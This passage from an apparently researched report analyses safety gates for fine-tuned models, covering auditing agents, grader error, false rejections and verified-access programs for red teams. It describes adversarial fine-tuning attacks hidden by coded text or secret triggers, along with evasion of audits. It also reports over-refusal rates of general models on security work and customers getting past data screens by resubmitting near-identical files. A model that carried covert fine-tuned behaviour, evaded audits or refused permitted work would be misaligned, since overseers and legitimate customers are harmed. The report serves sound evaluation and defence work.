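Real models' scores vary more than the sampling formula suggests, because training is also partly random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Both scores are far too high to pass any sensible threshold, but a much smaller difference would change the verdict for a model close to the threshold.

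In the same study, the researchers tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The tuned models were safer than the original on average, but scores still varied widely across five models trained on the same data. One job passed OpenAI's safety check in about 13 minutes, according to its log. The researchers took the results as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service, but they couldn't see what those safeguards were.

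Testers can reduce the variation by running each prompt more than once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict from 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, rising to 95% with three answers, and the paper recommends at least three. This advice is questionable for a release gate, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer 8 times in 20 counts as safe by majority vote, yet a user who keeps asking will soon get a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeated sampling can expose unsafe behavior after a model has initially refused.

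A provider with a fixed budget will usually learn more about a category from 300 different prompts than from 100 prompts asked three times. Repeating prompts is more useful in close cases, such as a model with five or six failures, because it shows whether the model fails on a few prompts every time or on many prompts occasionally.

### An auditing agent in place of a fixed test

A fixed set of prompts is weak against deliberate attacks, so some researchers have tried having an AI agent investigate each model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a customer's training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent could read and summarize examples, question both models, write code, and run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. It could also adapt those requests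 to what it found in the training file. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted the model as adversarial if the score reached a threshold.

The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five benign models, all tuned through OpenAI's service. They ran 20 independent audits of each model with each set of tools. Some attacks hid their purpose in coded text or behind a secret trigger. Others used examples that looked harmless individually, or put a small amount of bad data in a large ordinary file. This was a harder test than a typical mix of harmful jobs because the researchers chose attacks that had already evaded existing defenses.

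| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false positives | With 1% false positives | With 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 330 standard requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, with all tools and a threshold of 9. The standard requests alone detected only 19.4%, so reading the training file and adapting the questions helped a lot.

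But the 1% false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. If the audits were independent, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. But they were repeated audits of only five models, so even that range is too narrow.

Some of the false positives may not have been mistakes. One of the benign models was trained on Alpaca, a dataset that had weakened safeguards in earlier experiments. Another, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong auditor can get a harmful answer out of a benign model with enough effort. A provider therefore has to decide whether its gate should block accidental damage as well as deliberate attacks, because that determines which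 rejections count as false positives.

An audit that used only the training file and questions to both models cost roughly $1 and took about 24 turns over several minutes. That was less than 1% of the average $120 the researchers paid to tune a model, but it would be several times the training bill for a 50-example job. This audit detected 20.3% of attacks at the 1% false-positive rate. The version that detected 56.2% costs more, but the paper doesn't give its price.

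The $1 audit would cost $10,000 for the 10,000 jobs in the earlier example. If all 50 harmful jobs were attacks like these, it would catch about 10 harmful models and wrongly reject about 100 harmless ones. That is about $1,000 in computing and ten false rejections for each harmful model caught. With all tools, the agent would catch about 28 harmful models and still wrongly reject about 100 harmless ones, so 22% of its rejections would be right.

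Egler and colleagues also had a second agent review ten separate audits and investigate further before giving the final score. When the agents could only read the training file and question both models, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. The full process should cost at least ten times as much as one audit, or more than $10 per job. A provider could reserve it for jobs that a cheaper test had flagged, but it would then miss any attack that the cheaper test missed.

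Egler and colleagues don't consider the agent ready for production, because attackers could frequently evade it. Later research has tried looking inside the model. *CANARY* (2026) searches a model's internal states for traces of harmful tuning that don't yet appear in its answers. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a component that trains the model to report what it has learned. On nine covertly tuned models, the reports identified the hidden behavior 57.8% of the time on average. That figure isn't comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because the method made five guesses per model and any correct guess counted as a success. To use the method as a gate, a provider would first need a rule for when a guess justifies rejecting a model and a measurement of how often that rule rejects harmless ones.

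### A dataset that passed and then failed

When an OpenAI customer's newer models failed the safety check, the customer retried a dataset that had passed earlier. It failed this time, although the data hadn't changed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread from October 2025, the customer asked whether something had changed on OpenAI's side. The reply announced a fix but didn't explain what had gone wrong.

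OpenAI could have changed the prompts, the grader or a threshold, or the evaluation could have broken down. The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers' evaluations stopped with an error before producing a pass or fail result. Someone there asked for a release note or change log and was told there was no further information to share. The identical replies suggest that both problems had the same cause. If so, the first customer's model may never have been properly tested.

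Chance is another possibility. Even if the provider had changed nothing, a model with a 3% failure rate in all 13 categories would have a 22% chance of passing one 100-prompt test and failing the next. But the customer had seen more than one failure, and OpenAI confirmed in its reply that something needed fixing, so a fault on OpenAI's side is more likely.

The customer couldn't tell which of these explanations was right, because a pass or fail alone doesn't show how close the model was to the threshold or which version of the test was used. OpenAI could have compared the two sets of answers if it had kept them. A provider should at least record which versions of the prompt sets, graders and thresholds produced each verdict. It should also count crashed evaluations separately from failed models, or an outage will look like a sudden rise in harmful models.

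### What to check before changing the threshold or the grader

Replacing the grader changes what the threshold means. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the measured success rate of attacks written in less common languages was 96.0% with simple keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model given more detailed scoring instructions. Providers are unlikely to swap one of those graders for the other, but even a small difference between graders can change whether a model near a 5% threshold passes.

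A provider can correct for the grader's errors if it knows how often they happen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that, applied to harmful answers, reads

true rate = (m + s − 1) / (s + h − 1)

where m is the measured rate of harmful answers, h is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and s is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes.

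If a grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, a customer's model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time will have a measured rate of 4.6%. With a new grader that still flags 90% of harmful answers but flags 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 7.6%. If a category has 100 prompts and allows at most five failures, the same model has an 8% chance of failing it with a perfect grader, 32% with the old one and 77% with the new one.

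To estimate h and s, the provider needs a set of answers that people have labeled. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the provider can replace the grader without new human labels, as long as it runs the new grader on the existing labeled set. The paper also describes a correction that requires labels specific to one model, but the provider would then need new labels for every customer. Reusing the same labeled set is cheaper, but it assumes that the grader makes the same errors on the customer's model as it did on the labeled answers.

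That assumption can fail badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels, on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. The graders often performed close to chance. For one grader, the researchers tried every possible cutoff on answers from a Llama model. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cutoff would have made the grader reliable. Combining several graders wasn't enough either, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

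These results probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary gate, because the researchers labeled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful. That left out the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. But whether a model passes the gate depends on the flagged answers, so the provider should have people check a good number of them, in every category and from many different tuned models, along with some answers that the grader passed.

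The people labeling answers need a clear definition of failure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a tuned Llama model, when asked for insults to use at a family dinner, replied with a harmless sentence about the economy. The grader counted this as a failure because the model hadn't refused. A provider that wants to block harmful models, rather than models that fail to refuse, would have to grade that answer differently.

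Next, the provider should run the old and new versions of the check on the same models and look at every verdict that changes. These models should include untouched base models, tuned models known to be harmless, and models the provider has deliberately made harmful in different ways. If many harmless models change from pass to fail, the provider can adjust the threshold before any customer notices.

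A test on a few dozen models will reveal a badly set threshold but not a moderately wrong one. If the true false-rejection rate is 2%, the check will wrongly reject about one of 48 harmless models on average, and if the rate doubles, about two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a provider would need to test about 1,100 harmless models with each version of the check. It would need fewer if it ran both versions on the same models, because it could then examine the verdicts that changed.

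It also helps to change one thing at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, increased the average harmfulness of the tuned Llama models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* but made no clear difference for the Mistral ones. If a provider changes the temperature and the grader together, it won't know which one caused a jump in rejections. A sensible precaution is to run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, with only the old one determining which models pass. When the new version takes effect, the provider can contact customers whose rejected models would have passed under it.

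## Handling legitimate medical, security and red-teaming customers

Hospitals keep notes about suicide attempts and security companies write working attack code, both for legitimate purposes, but their models are more likely to fail a release gate than a model that sorts invoices. The remedy depends on why the gate rejected the model. The grader may have misjudged harmless content, tuning may have removed the model's refusals, or the customer's work may require output that the provider's policy forbids.

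| Why the gate rejects the customer | Hypothetical example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misjudges harmless content | A hospital tunes a model to summarize psychiatric notes, and the data screen flags the notes as self-harm content | Correct the grader, and have a person check the flagged lines |
| The model has lost refusals that the work never calls for | A bank's security team tunes a model to sort alerts by urgency, and the model now also helps with fraud | Repair the model, or release it for that task only |
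| The work requires output that the policy forbids | A red team tunes a model to write attack code for use on its clients' systems | Verified access |

A red team imitates an attacker, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses in a system. The most common form of this work is penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems, but some red teams attack AI models.

The wrong remedy can make things worse. Giving the hospital verified access would loosen its model's safeguards unnecessarily, because the hospital needed only a correct label. Adjusting the grader until it passed the red team's attack code would let criminals' attack code pass too.

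### Medical and violent content in training files

Microsoft's published severity scale for Azure's content filters runs from safe through low and medium to high, and the default threshold is medium. Text that mentions self-harm in a medical context counts as safe, and a person's account of harming themselves and seeking help counts as low. Under these definitions, it would usually be a mistake for a data screen using the scale to reject a hospital's psychiatric notes.

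Such mistakes are probably more common in some countries than in others. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for these categories on eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. A hospital that writes its notes in Polish therefore has more reason to expect errors than one that writes them in English.

A pathology department could need an exception to the policy. Its work is as ordinary as a surgeon's, but the scale rates images of autopsies as medium, under both violence and self-harm, and images of wounds and surgical treatment as safe. A classifier that flags an autopsy photograph is applying the scale correctly, so a more accurate classifier would flag it more reliably. Text about terrorism has the same problem, because a reference to a terrorist group counts as medium even if the writer doesn't endorse the group.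 Azure's data screen for fine-tuning covers the same four categories and also works by severity, so it probably uses this scale or a similar one.

The violence classifier that Azure's data screen rejected in February 2025 is a harder case. The error message that Ayala quoted put the number 70 next to "violence", apparently a count of flagged lines. It named the validation file, which holds examples the customer keeps out of training to measure progress. A classifier reads violent text and returns a label, and training rewards it only for the label, not for producing the text. The grader may therefore have been right that the lines were violent without providing any evidence of whether the tuned model would be harmful.

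A data screen could avoid this by scoring the answers in a training file separately from the inputs. Most legitimate customers' classifier training files would then pass. But an attacker could disguise harmful answers as coded labels, so the provider would still need to test the finished model.

### Rejected images

Customers who train on images must follow separate rules. According to its *Vision fine-tuning*, OpenAI excludes any image that contains people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots). These rules affect many customers whose projects are not about people.

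In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI representative wrote that the company wished it had "better precision" in telling harmful datasets from harmless ones, and was working on it. The representative also acknowledged that the moderation system sometimes blocks images by mistake.

The customer who started the thread, wguo6358, was training on photographs of industrial settings and reported that the system had wrongly flagged almost 80% of them. The representative looked up the file and asked what was in 12 of the first 16 examples. The customer realized that some of the photographs accidentally included human faces, and the representative confirmed that faces weren't allowed. The system may therefore have correctly applied a very broad rule in many of these cases. If so, a better grader wouldn't have prevented those flags, though cropping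 the photographs might have.

Someone else in the thread reported about 100 false positives in 22,000 images, or 0.5%. The true rate may be lower, because the error message at the time was the same for policy violations and failed image downloads. Another customer wanted to label AI-generated cartoon characters. The representative replied that cartoons counted as people, because someone could build harmful applications even with drawings.

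In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer whose dataset was mostly plant photographs lost 1,730 of 9,443 examples, or 18%. The reasons OpenAI gave included children, faces and people, but also bad links and invalid file formats. Without a breakdown by reason, the 18% can't be used as an error rate for the content check.

Hassan K (2025) posted Azure's breakdown of the problems in a dataset of engineering documents and pictures of equipment. Azure skipped about a third of the dataset. Of the 1,062 problems in the error message, 889 were files that Azure didn't recognize as images and 35 concerned size. Only 138 concerned content, and 131 of those were suspected CAPTCHAs. A technical drawing full of letters and lines could plausibly look like one. But Azure rejected the file because it had skipped more than 200 examples, so the 138 content flags alone wouldn't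 have been enough.

A fixed limit of 200 skipped images is also harder on large datasets. If the screen wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless images, a customer with 10,000 of them will lose about 50 and can train on the rest, but a customer with 50,000 will lose about 250 and the whole job will fail. A limit on the share of skipped images would treat both customers the same.

### A model that has lost refusals it doesn't need

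The bank in the table wants a model that reads a security alert and answers "urgent", "routine" or "false alarm". Its training file contains thousands of alerts and no refusals. After training, the model sorts alerts well, but it also explains how to commit fraud when tested with prompts that request it. The gate correctly counts those answers as harmful, even though the bank is right that its staff will never ask for them.

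The bank could try to repair the model by adding examples of proper refusals to the file. This may not be enough, since the best mixture Qi and colleagues tested in 2023 left the Alpaca model's harmfulness rate well above its original level. An earlier checkpoint might also pass, because neighboring checkpoints can differ in safety.

The provider can also release the model with restrictions. It hosts the weights, so it can fix the system prompt and allow only the three permitted answers as output. The model then can't explain fraud to anyone, whatever it has learned. An attacker could still plant instructions in the text of an alert and get the wrong label back. That would be a serious problem for the bank, but the gate isn't meant to prevent it. The provider should run the model evaluation again with the restrictions in place, which would cost about $11 for one GPT-4.1 mini checkpoint in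 the earlier budget.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* already makes a similar distinction for outside products that use its models for security work. It accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. The program's rules don't mention fine-tuned models, but a release gate could use the same idea. That approach wouldn't work for a general assistant that has to write free text.

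Verified access would be a poor choice for a bank whose fine-tuned model is missing refusals. Confirming that the bank is real doesn't restore them, and the bank gains nothing from a model that helps with fraud.

### Red teams and output the policy forbids

If a red team's model and a criminal's model both write a working attack when asked, a grader cannot tell from the answers which customer has permission to use such a model. An ordinary Azure customer who tried to build an attack-writing model like the one in Microsoft's safety-testing tool would therefore risk failing the pre-release safety check.

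Security customers already have trouble with models they haven't tuned. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI published measurements the same day in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak, its program for verified security customers, has a mainly defensive tier called Blue and an attack-testing tier called Red. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several attacks, and counted how many they completed.

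| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the separate system that screens security requests, but the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals in this test came from the model's own training. Looser filters therefore wouldn't have helped a red team much. It needed a model trained to refuse less, which OpenAI provided with GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model would probably have failed the "illicit" category of OpenAI's gate for fine-tuned models if a customer had submitted it.

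These numbers don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol refuses by mistake. OpenAI designed the test to demonstrate a new product, and it didn't publish the number of requests or say how it chose them. One published request was for a tool to get past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt Chrome's cookies. A penetration tester could use that, but so could a thief trying to take over someone's accounts. A refusal is a mistake only if the person asking has permission, which the request alone doesn't show.

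### Why refusal rates don't give the gate's error rate

Two older benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure mistaken refusals more directly, using safe questions that sound dangerous. But even a perfect over-refusal score in medicine or security wouldn't show how many legitimate customers a release gate rejects.

A model that refused every request would pass the release gate, because the model evaluation counts only how often a model answers harmful requests. The same model would get the worst possible score on an over-refusal test, which counts refusals of harmless requests.

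A grader's error rate on individual answers is more useful to the provider, but the provider still has to combine it with the pass threshold. Suppose the hospital's model never gives a harmful answer, and the provider tests it with 200 self-harm prompts and allows up to ten flagged answers. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of the answers, the model has less than a 1% chance of failing. If it wrongly flags 8%, perhaps because the answers contain many clinical terms, the model has a 93% chance of failing.

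A provider can directly measure how often its safety check rejects legitimate customers by collecting harmless tuning jobs from hospitals and security teams, with their permission, and running them through the check. The provider should report the results separately for each field. Most customers don't work with sensitive material, so the average rejection rate could be low even if the check rejected half the hospitals.

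### What verified access requires and unlocks

A provider can learn things from a customer's identity and purpose that it can't learn from a model's answers. Existing programs differ mainly in how much evidence they require.

OpenAI says an individual needs a paid plan, strong account security and a physical security key for Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Organizations apply separately and may have to describe their security work and the systems they will use.

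Approval covers less than customers might expect. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed reduced refusals under Daybreak Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models in the list generally kept their standard safeguards unless the organization also had Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, the latest security model, needed a further approval. Customers also have to switch Daybreak on, so an approved security team may keep getting refusals because nobody has done so.

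Anthropic's program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins, and Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing attack code. Specialized Access is for attack tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review applications for it together.

To get Red Team Access, an organization must attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and limits outgoing network traffic. A penetration-testing firm can prove its work with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a test report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

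Anthropic loosens only its cyber safeguards for these customers, and it forbids some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion. A release gate could be just as selective. For example, OpenAI could allow a verified red team's model more failures in the "illicit" category and still apply the usual limits to sexual content involving minors or threats of violence.

OpenAI has separate programs for biology, where the same information can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats.

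OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a more restricted program, open only to select institutions with service agreements. The program gives them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks output associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. OpenAI also offers a life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, to institutions that pass a review of their research purpose and OpenAI's tests of governance and safety.

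These biology programs wouldn't necessarily help the hospital with its psychiatric notes. Their approved uses include clinical work, but the hospital's problem is a self-harm classifier, and the terms contain nothing about loosening one.

Microsoft's approval covers whichever content filters the customer wants to change, so it could help hospitals and moderation companies as well as security teams. Microsoft offers it only to customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible program.

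### Whether verified access covers fine-tuning

OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of these programs cover models the companies have already trained, but don't mention fine-tuning. Ayala found that Microsoft's approval doesn't extend to the safety check on fine-tuning, so a customer approved to receive violent text from a model may still not be allowed to train a model on it.

In a brief comment in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, OpenAI's representative said that customers could fine-tune on images of people only if they had a high enough "trust tier". OpenAI assigned these tiers by reviewing the use cases of partners "big and small", and customers couldn't gain access by paying more. This is the closest thing to verified access for fine-tuning in the public record, but the representative didn't say how to apply or how many partners had been accepted.

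Microsoft may also have an informal route. Hassan K wrote that speakers at Ignite, a Microsoft conference, had told customers to contact the support team if they needed to disable checks. That is one customer's account of a conference talk, and Ayala evidently didn't know of such a route a week earlier.

Most newly verified OpenAI customers can no longer start fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A red team that joined Daybreak Red in August could use GPT-5.6-Cyber but couldn't train a version on its own reports unless it was already an active fine-tuning customer.

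A ready-made model for verified customers is much cheaper to check than hundreds of separately tuned ones. OpenAI can test GPT-5.6-Cyber thoroughly once and spread the cost over everyone who uses it. This is worse for customers whose work depends on their own data, such as a company that uses an unusual programming language or has a private archive of past attacks.

### How long approval takes and who is left out

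| Program | Who can apply | Stated review time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems | No target |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Not given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Not given |
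| OpenAI biology research | Organizations | Not given |

Approval can be much faster than the target. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved three hours later. The newsletter explains that Anthropic looks for public work under the applicant's name, such as published research or conference talks. This is a single case from an earlier version of the program. An unofficial copy of a Microsoft FAQ gives 5 to 10 business days for Azure's modified filters.

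Even two days is far longer than a model evaluation takes, but the customer waits only once. If a review takes two hours of staff time, at the $60 an hour assumed earlier for human reviewers, it costs the provider $120. That works out to $2.40 per job for a customer who runs 50 jobs. For a customer who tunes a single model, the $120 may be more than the training bill.

This gives providers a reason to favor large customers, and their access rules already favor them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its attack-testing tiers, so an independent penetration tester can't get the access that an employee of a big firm can. A new firm without an accreditation or a published discovery has to wait a year before it can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Academic labs can get access to GPT-Rosalind, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits this to US universities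 and doesn't include access through the API, the interface software uses to call a model.

Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. On Azure, a small company without a Microsoft account team may not be eligible, however good its reasons. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) reported constant trouble with Azure's filters and said that Microsoft had rejected an application to change them. nonplasmic didn't say what the company does and had asked for the filters to be removed completely, so the refusal may have been reasonable.

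Companies that sell to other companies face further restrictions. OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak in products for outside users and refers them to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. It isn't yet accepting applications for products such as a security assistant that a start-up tunes for its clients to chat with.

### The case against exemptions

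An exemption gives a customer access to a model with fewer safeguards and relies on the customer to prevent unauthorized use. Someone who steals the customer's password can use the same model without passing any check, so both companies attach security rules to their programs. Under Defense Access, Anthropic requires API keys, the credentials that software uses to connect, to expire within seven days, and it will stop allowing API keys in that tier on 15 December 2026. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

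An advantage of hosted fine-tuning is that a thief who breaks into a customer's account can use the tuned model but can't take its weights. The provider can therefore shut the model down when it notices the break-in, though any attack code the thief has already obtained will still work.

Applicants may also lie. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This requirement makes false claims harder, but it is also why the programs favor established firms. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that they still reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards.

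Verification checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue and withdrew access from the people affected. It apologized and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI didn't explain whether the fault had let in people it should have rejected, but legitimate customers lost access either way.

A customer can pass every check and later misuse the model, or employ someone who does. OpenAI requires biology customers to tell it within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and to cover certain third-party claims against OpenAI that result from misuse of their access. Anthropic normally requires verified customers to let it retain data so that it can investigate. On Azure, some customers can apply for modified content filters and modified abuse monitoring. Granting both to the same customer would be risky, particularly for a tuned model,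 because Microsoft could then neither block a harmful answer nor find out about it afterward.

OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misalignment as well as misuse, meaning that a model may take harmful actions its user never intended. Verifying that a customer is legitimate does not reduce the misalignment risk. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have risky actions checked separately before the model carries them out.

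None of these objections rules out exemptions, but they do suggest limiting them to customers who can't work without one. Let q be the probability that a verified customer's model will cause serious harm. Suppose the gate would catch a share d of harmful models and wrongly reject a share r of harmless ones. With L and H as the losses from a false rejection and a missed harmful model, an exemption is worthwhile if

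q × d × H < (1 − q) × r × L

For a red team, the gate rejects nearly every model, whether or not the customer is honest, so d and r are both close to 1. If H is 100 times L, the provider should grant the exemption when q is below about 1%. For an ordinary customer, the gate might catch 90% of harmful models and wrongly reject only 2% of harmless ones. An exemption then benefits the customer very little, and at the same ratio of H to L it is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.02%, or one in 4,500. A provider that exempted every verified customer, including those whose work doesn't need it, would take on a lot of risk to prevent a few false rejections.

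## Explaining a rejection and reviewing it

A customer whose job fails gets a short automated message. How much the customer learns from it depends on the provider and on which part of the gate rejected the job.

| What failed | Reason given | Instruction to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Training file, OpenAI | "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or an attempt to produce such outputs | None |
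| Tuned model, OpenAI | The categories that missed their thresholds | Retrain with those categories in mind |
| Training file, Azure | The harm categories | "Please fix the data and try again." |
| Tuned model, Azure | The harm categories | "Please review your training data set and resubmit the job." |

The standard messages leave out the offending lines or answers, the score, the threshold and the grader. After a failed model evaluation, customers can also query the job's events for `moderation_checks` entries, which detail category results and enforcement. OpenAI doesn't say whether these include scores. It refers customers to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, for ideas about what to add to the training data.

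Microsoft seems to have intended to tell customers more about a rejected file. The error message that Ayala quoted has a field for samples of harmful lines, but it contains only the words "Line numbers" and an arrow. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, quoted an earlier version in which the space after "violence" was also blank. (RAI stands for responsible AI.) The numbers could have disappeared when the customers pasted the messages into the forum, but Cohen also complained that Azure's interface didn't show which rows caused the rejection.

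Customers can at least tell a crash from a rejection. The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* lists an internal error as the cause of the retries and includes no harm category.

### Files that pass the public moderation tool

Many customers have used OpenAI's free moderation classifier to find out what was wrong with a rejected file. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an academic researcher described trying to tune GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using data that included some crude language. OpenAI blocked the file, although the same task had worked with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support team advised the researcher to review the data, change any problem examples, and check the file with the moderation classifier before resubmitting it.

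Other customers in the thread had already tried this. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool flagged and got the same error. Another reported that the tool flagged nothing and scored no example above 0.12 in any category. A third had successfully trained on some examples that the tool flagged. The researcher then tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of short political statements from Twitter, and OpenAI blocked that too. Anyone can download the benchmark, so this report is the easiest to check.

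Stricter settings didn't solve the problem. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* removed every line that scored above 0.001, then removed by hand a few more that mentioned politics. OpenAI accepted the file, but only 15 of its 120 lines were left. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* used the same cutoff, found nothing to remove, and was still rejected. A low score on the public tool therefore doesn't guarantee that a file will pass.

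These reports don't show how often OpenAI's data screen is wrong. The customers were confident their files were harmless, but most of the files aren't public, and people whose files passed had little reason to post.

### Why the two results can differ

The moderation tool and OpenAI's evaluation of tuned models each have 13 categories but share only nine. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the tool also covers general harassment, general self-harm, graphic violence and violent illicit acts. It has no equivalent of the evaluation's "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive" categories. OpenAI defines propaganda as praise or assistance for an ideology that violates its policies. If the data screen also uses that category, it could explain why so many of the complaints involve political text, including one about election campaign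 emails.

The tool is also much better at some categories than others. OpenAI measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every harmful text without a false alarm. The tool scored 0.950 on sexual content, but 0.673 on self-harm instructions and 0.637 on threatening harassment. Even where the categories match, a better classifier would flag some text that the tool misses. Customers should want some of these extra flags, because the 2023 version of the tool missed most of the openly harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A data screen that always gave the same results as that version would have been nearly useless.

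Another difference is how much text the classifier checks at once. The customer who cut a file to 15 lines had a script that checked each message separately. But a question and answer that look harmless separately can be harmful together, such as a list of chemicals followed by "mix them in this order". The script in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* did better by joining the messages in each example before checking them, but it still flagged hardly anything and couldn't detect a pattern across the whole file. OpenAI also blocks files that attempt to create forbidden outputs, which may involve judging many examples together.

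Cohen's case has a simpler explanation. The file was for Azure, but Cohen used OpenAI's classifier to predict the result of Microsoft's data screen. The script also set a strict cutoff of 0.001 but never used it, so it removed only what the classifier flagged at its normal setting. The data included scenes from films and television, so some violence could easily have remained.

*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes a rejection that is harder to explain. A customer ran two jobs at the same time with the same training and validation data, except that the standing instructions were labeled "system" in one and "developer" in the other. OpenAI blocked one job, and the other finished. Either the label changed the classifier's result or the screen is partly random. In either case, a customer whose file is near the limit for rejection could get through by resubmitting almost the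 same file.

### The cost of guessing

When a rejection doesn't include line numbers, customers often split the file and submit each piece. If a single line caused the rejection, repeatedly halving a 1,000-line file finds it in about ten uploads. But OpenAI rejects files for having "too many" bad examples, which makes the search much harder.

Suppose the screen flags 30 of the 1,000 lines, spread evenly through the file, and the limit is 20 flagged lines. Each half has 15 flagged lines and passes, so the customer still doesn't know which lines to remove. If the limit is instead 2% of the lines, the halves and quarters all fail. Several customers in the thread reported that small subsets passed while the full dataset failed. That fits a limit on the number of flagged lines, though other explanations are possible.

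If each attempt takes an engineer 20 minutes to prepare and check, ten attempts cost $200 at $60 an hour. Training on a 50-example file costs less than a dollar, so the guesswork can easily be the most expensive part of the job. The customer may also damage the data by deleting examples. The academic researcher didn't want to delete any because the tuned model would no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and a classifier trained without the crude political statements would be worse at recognizing them.

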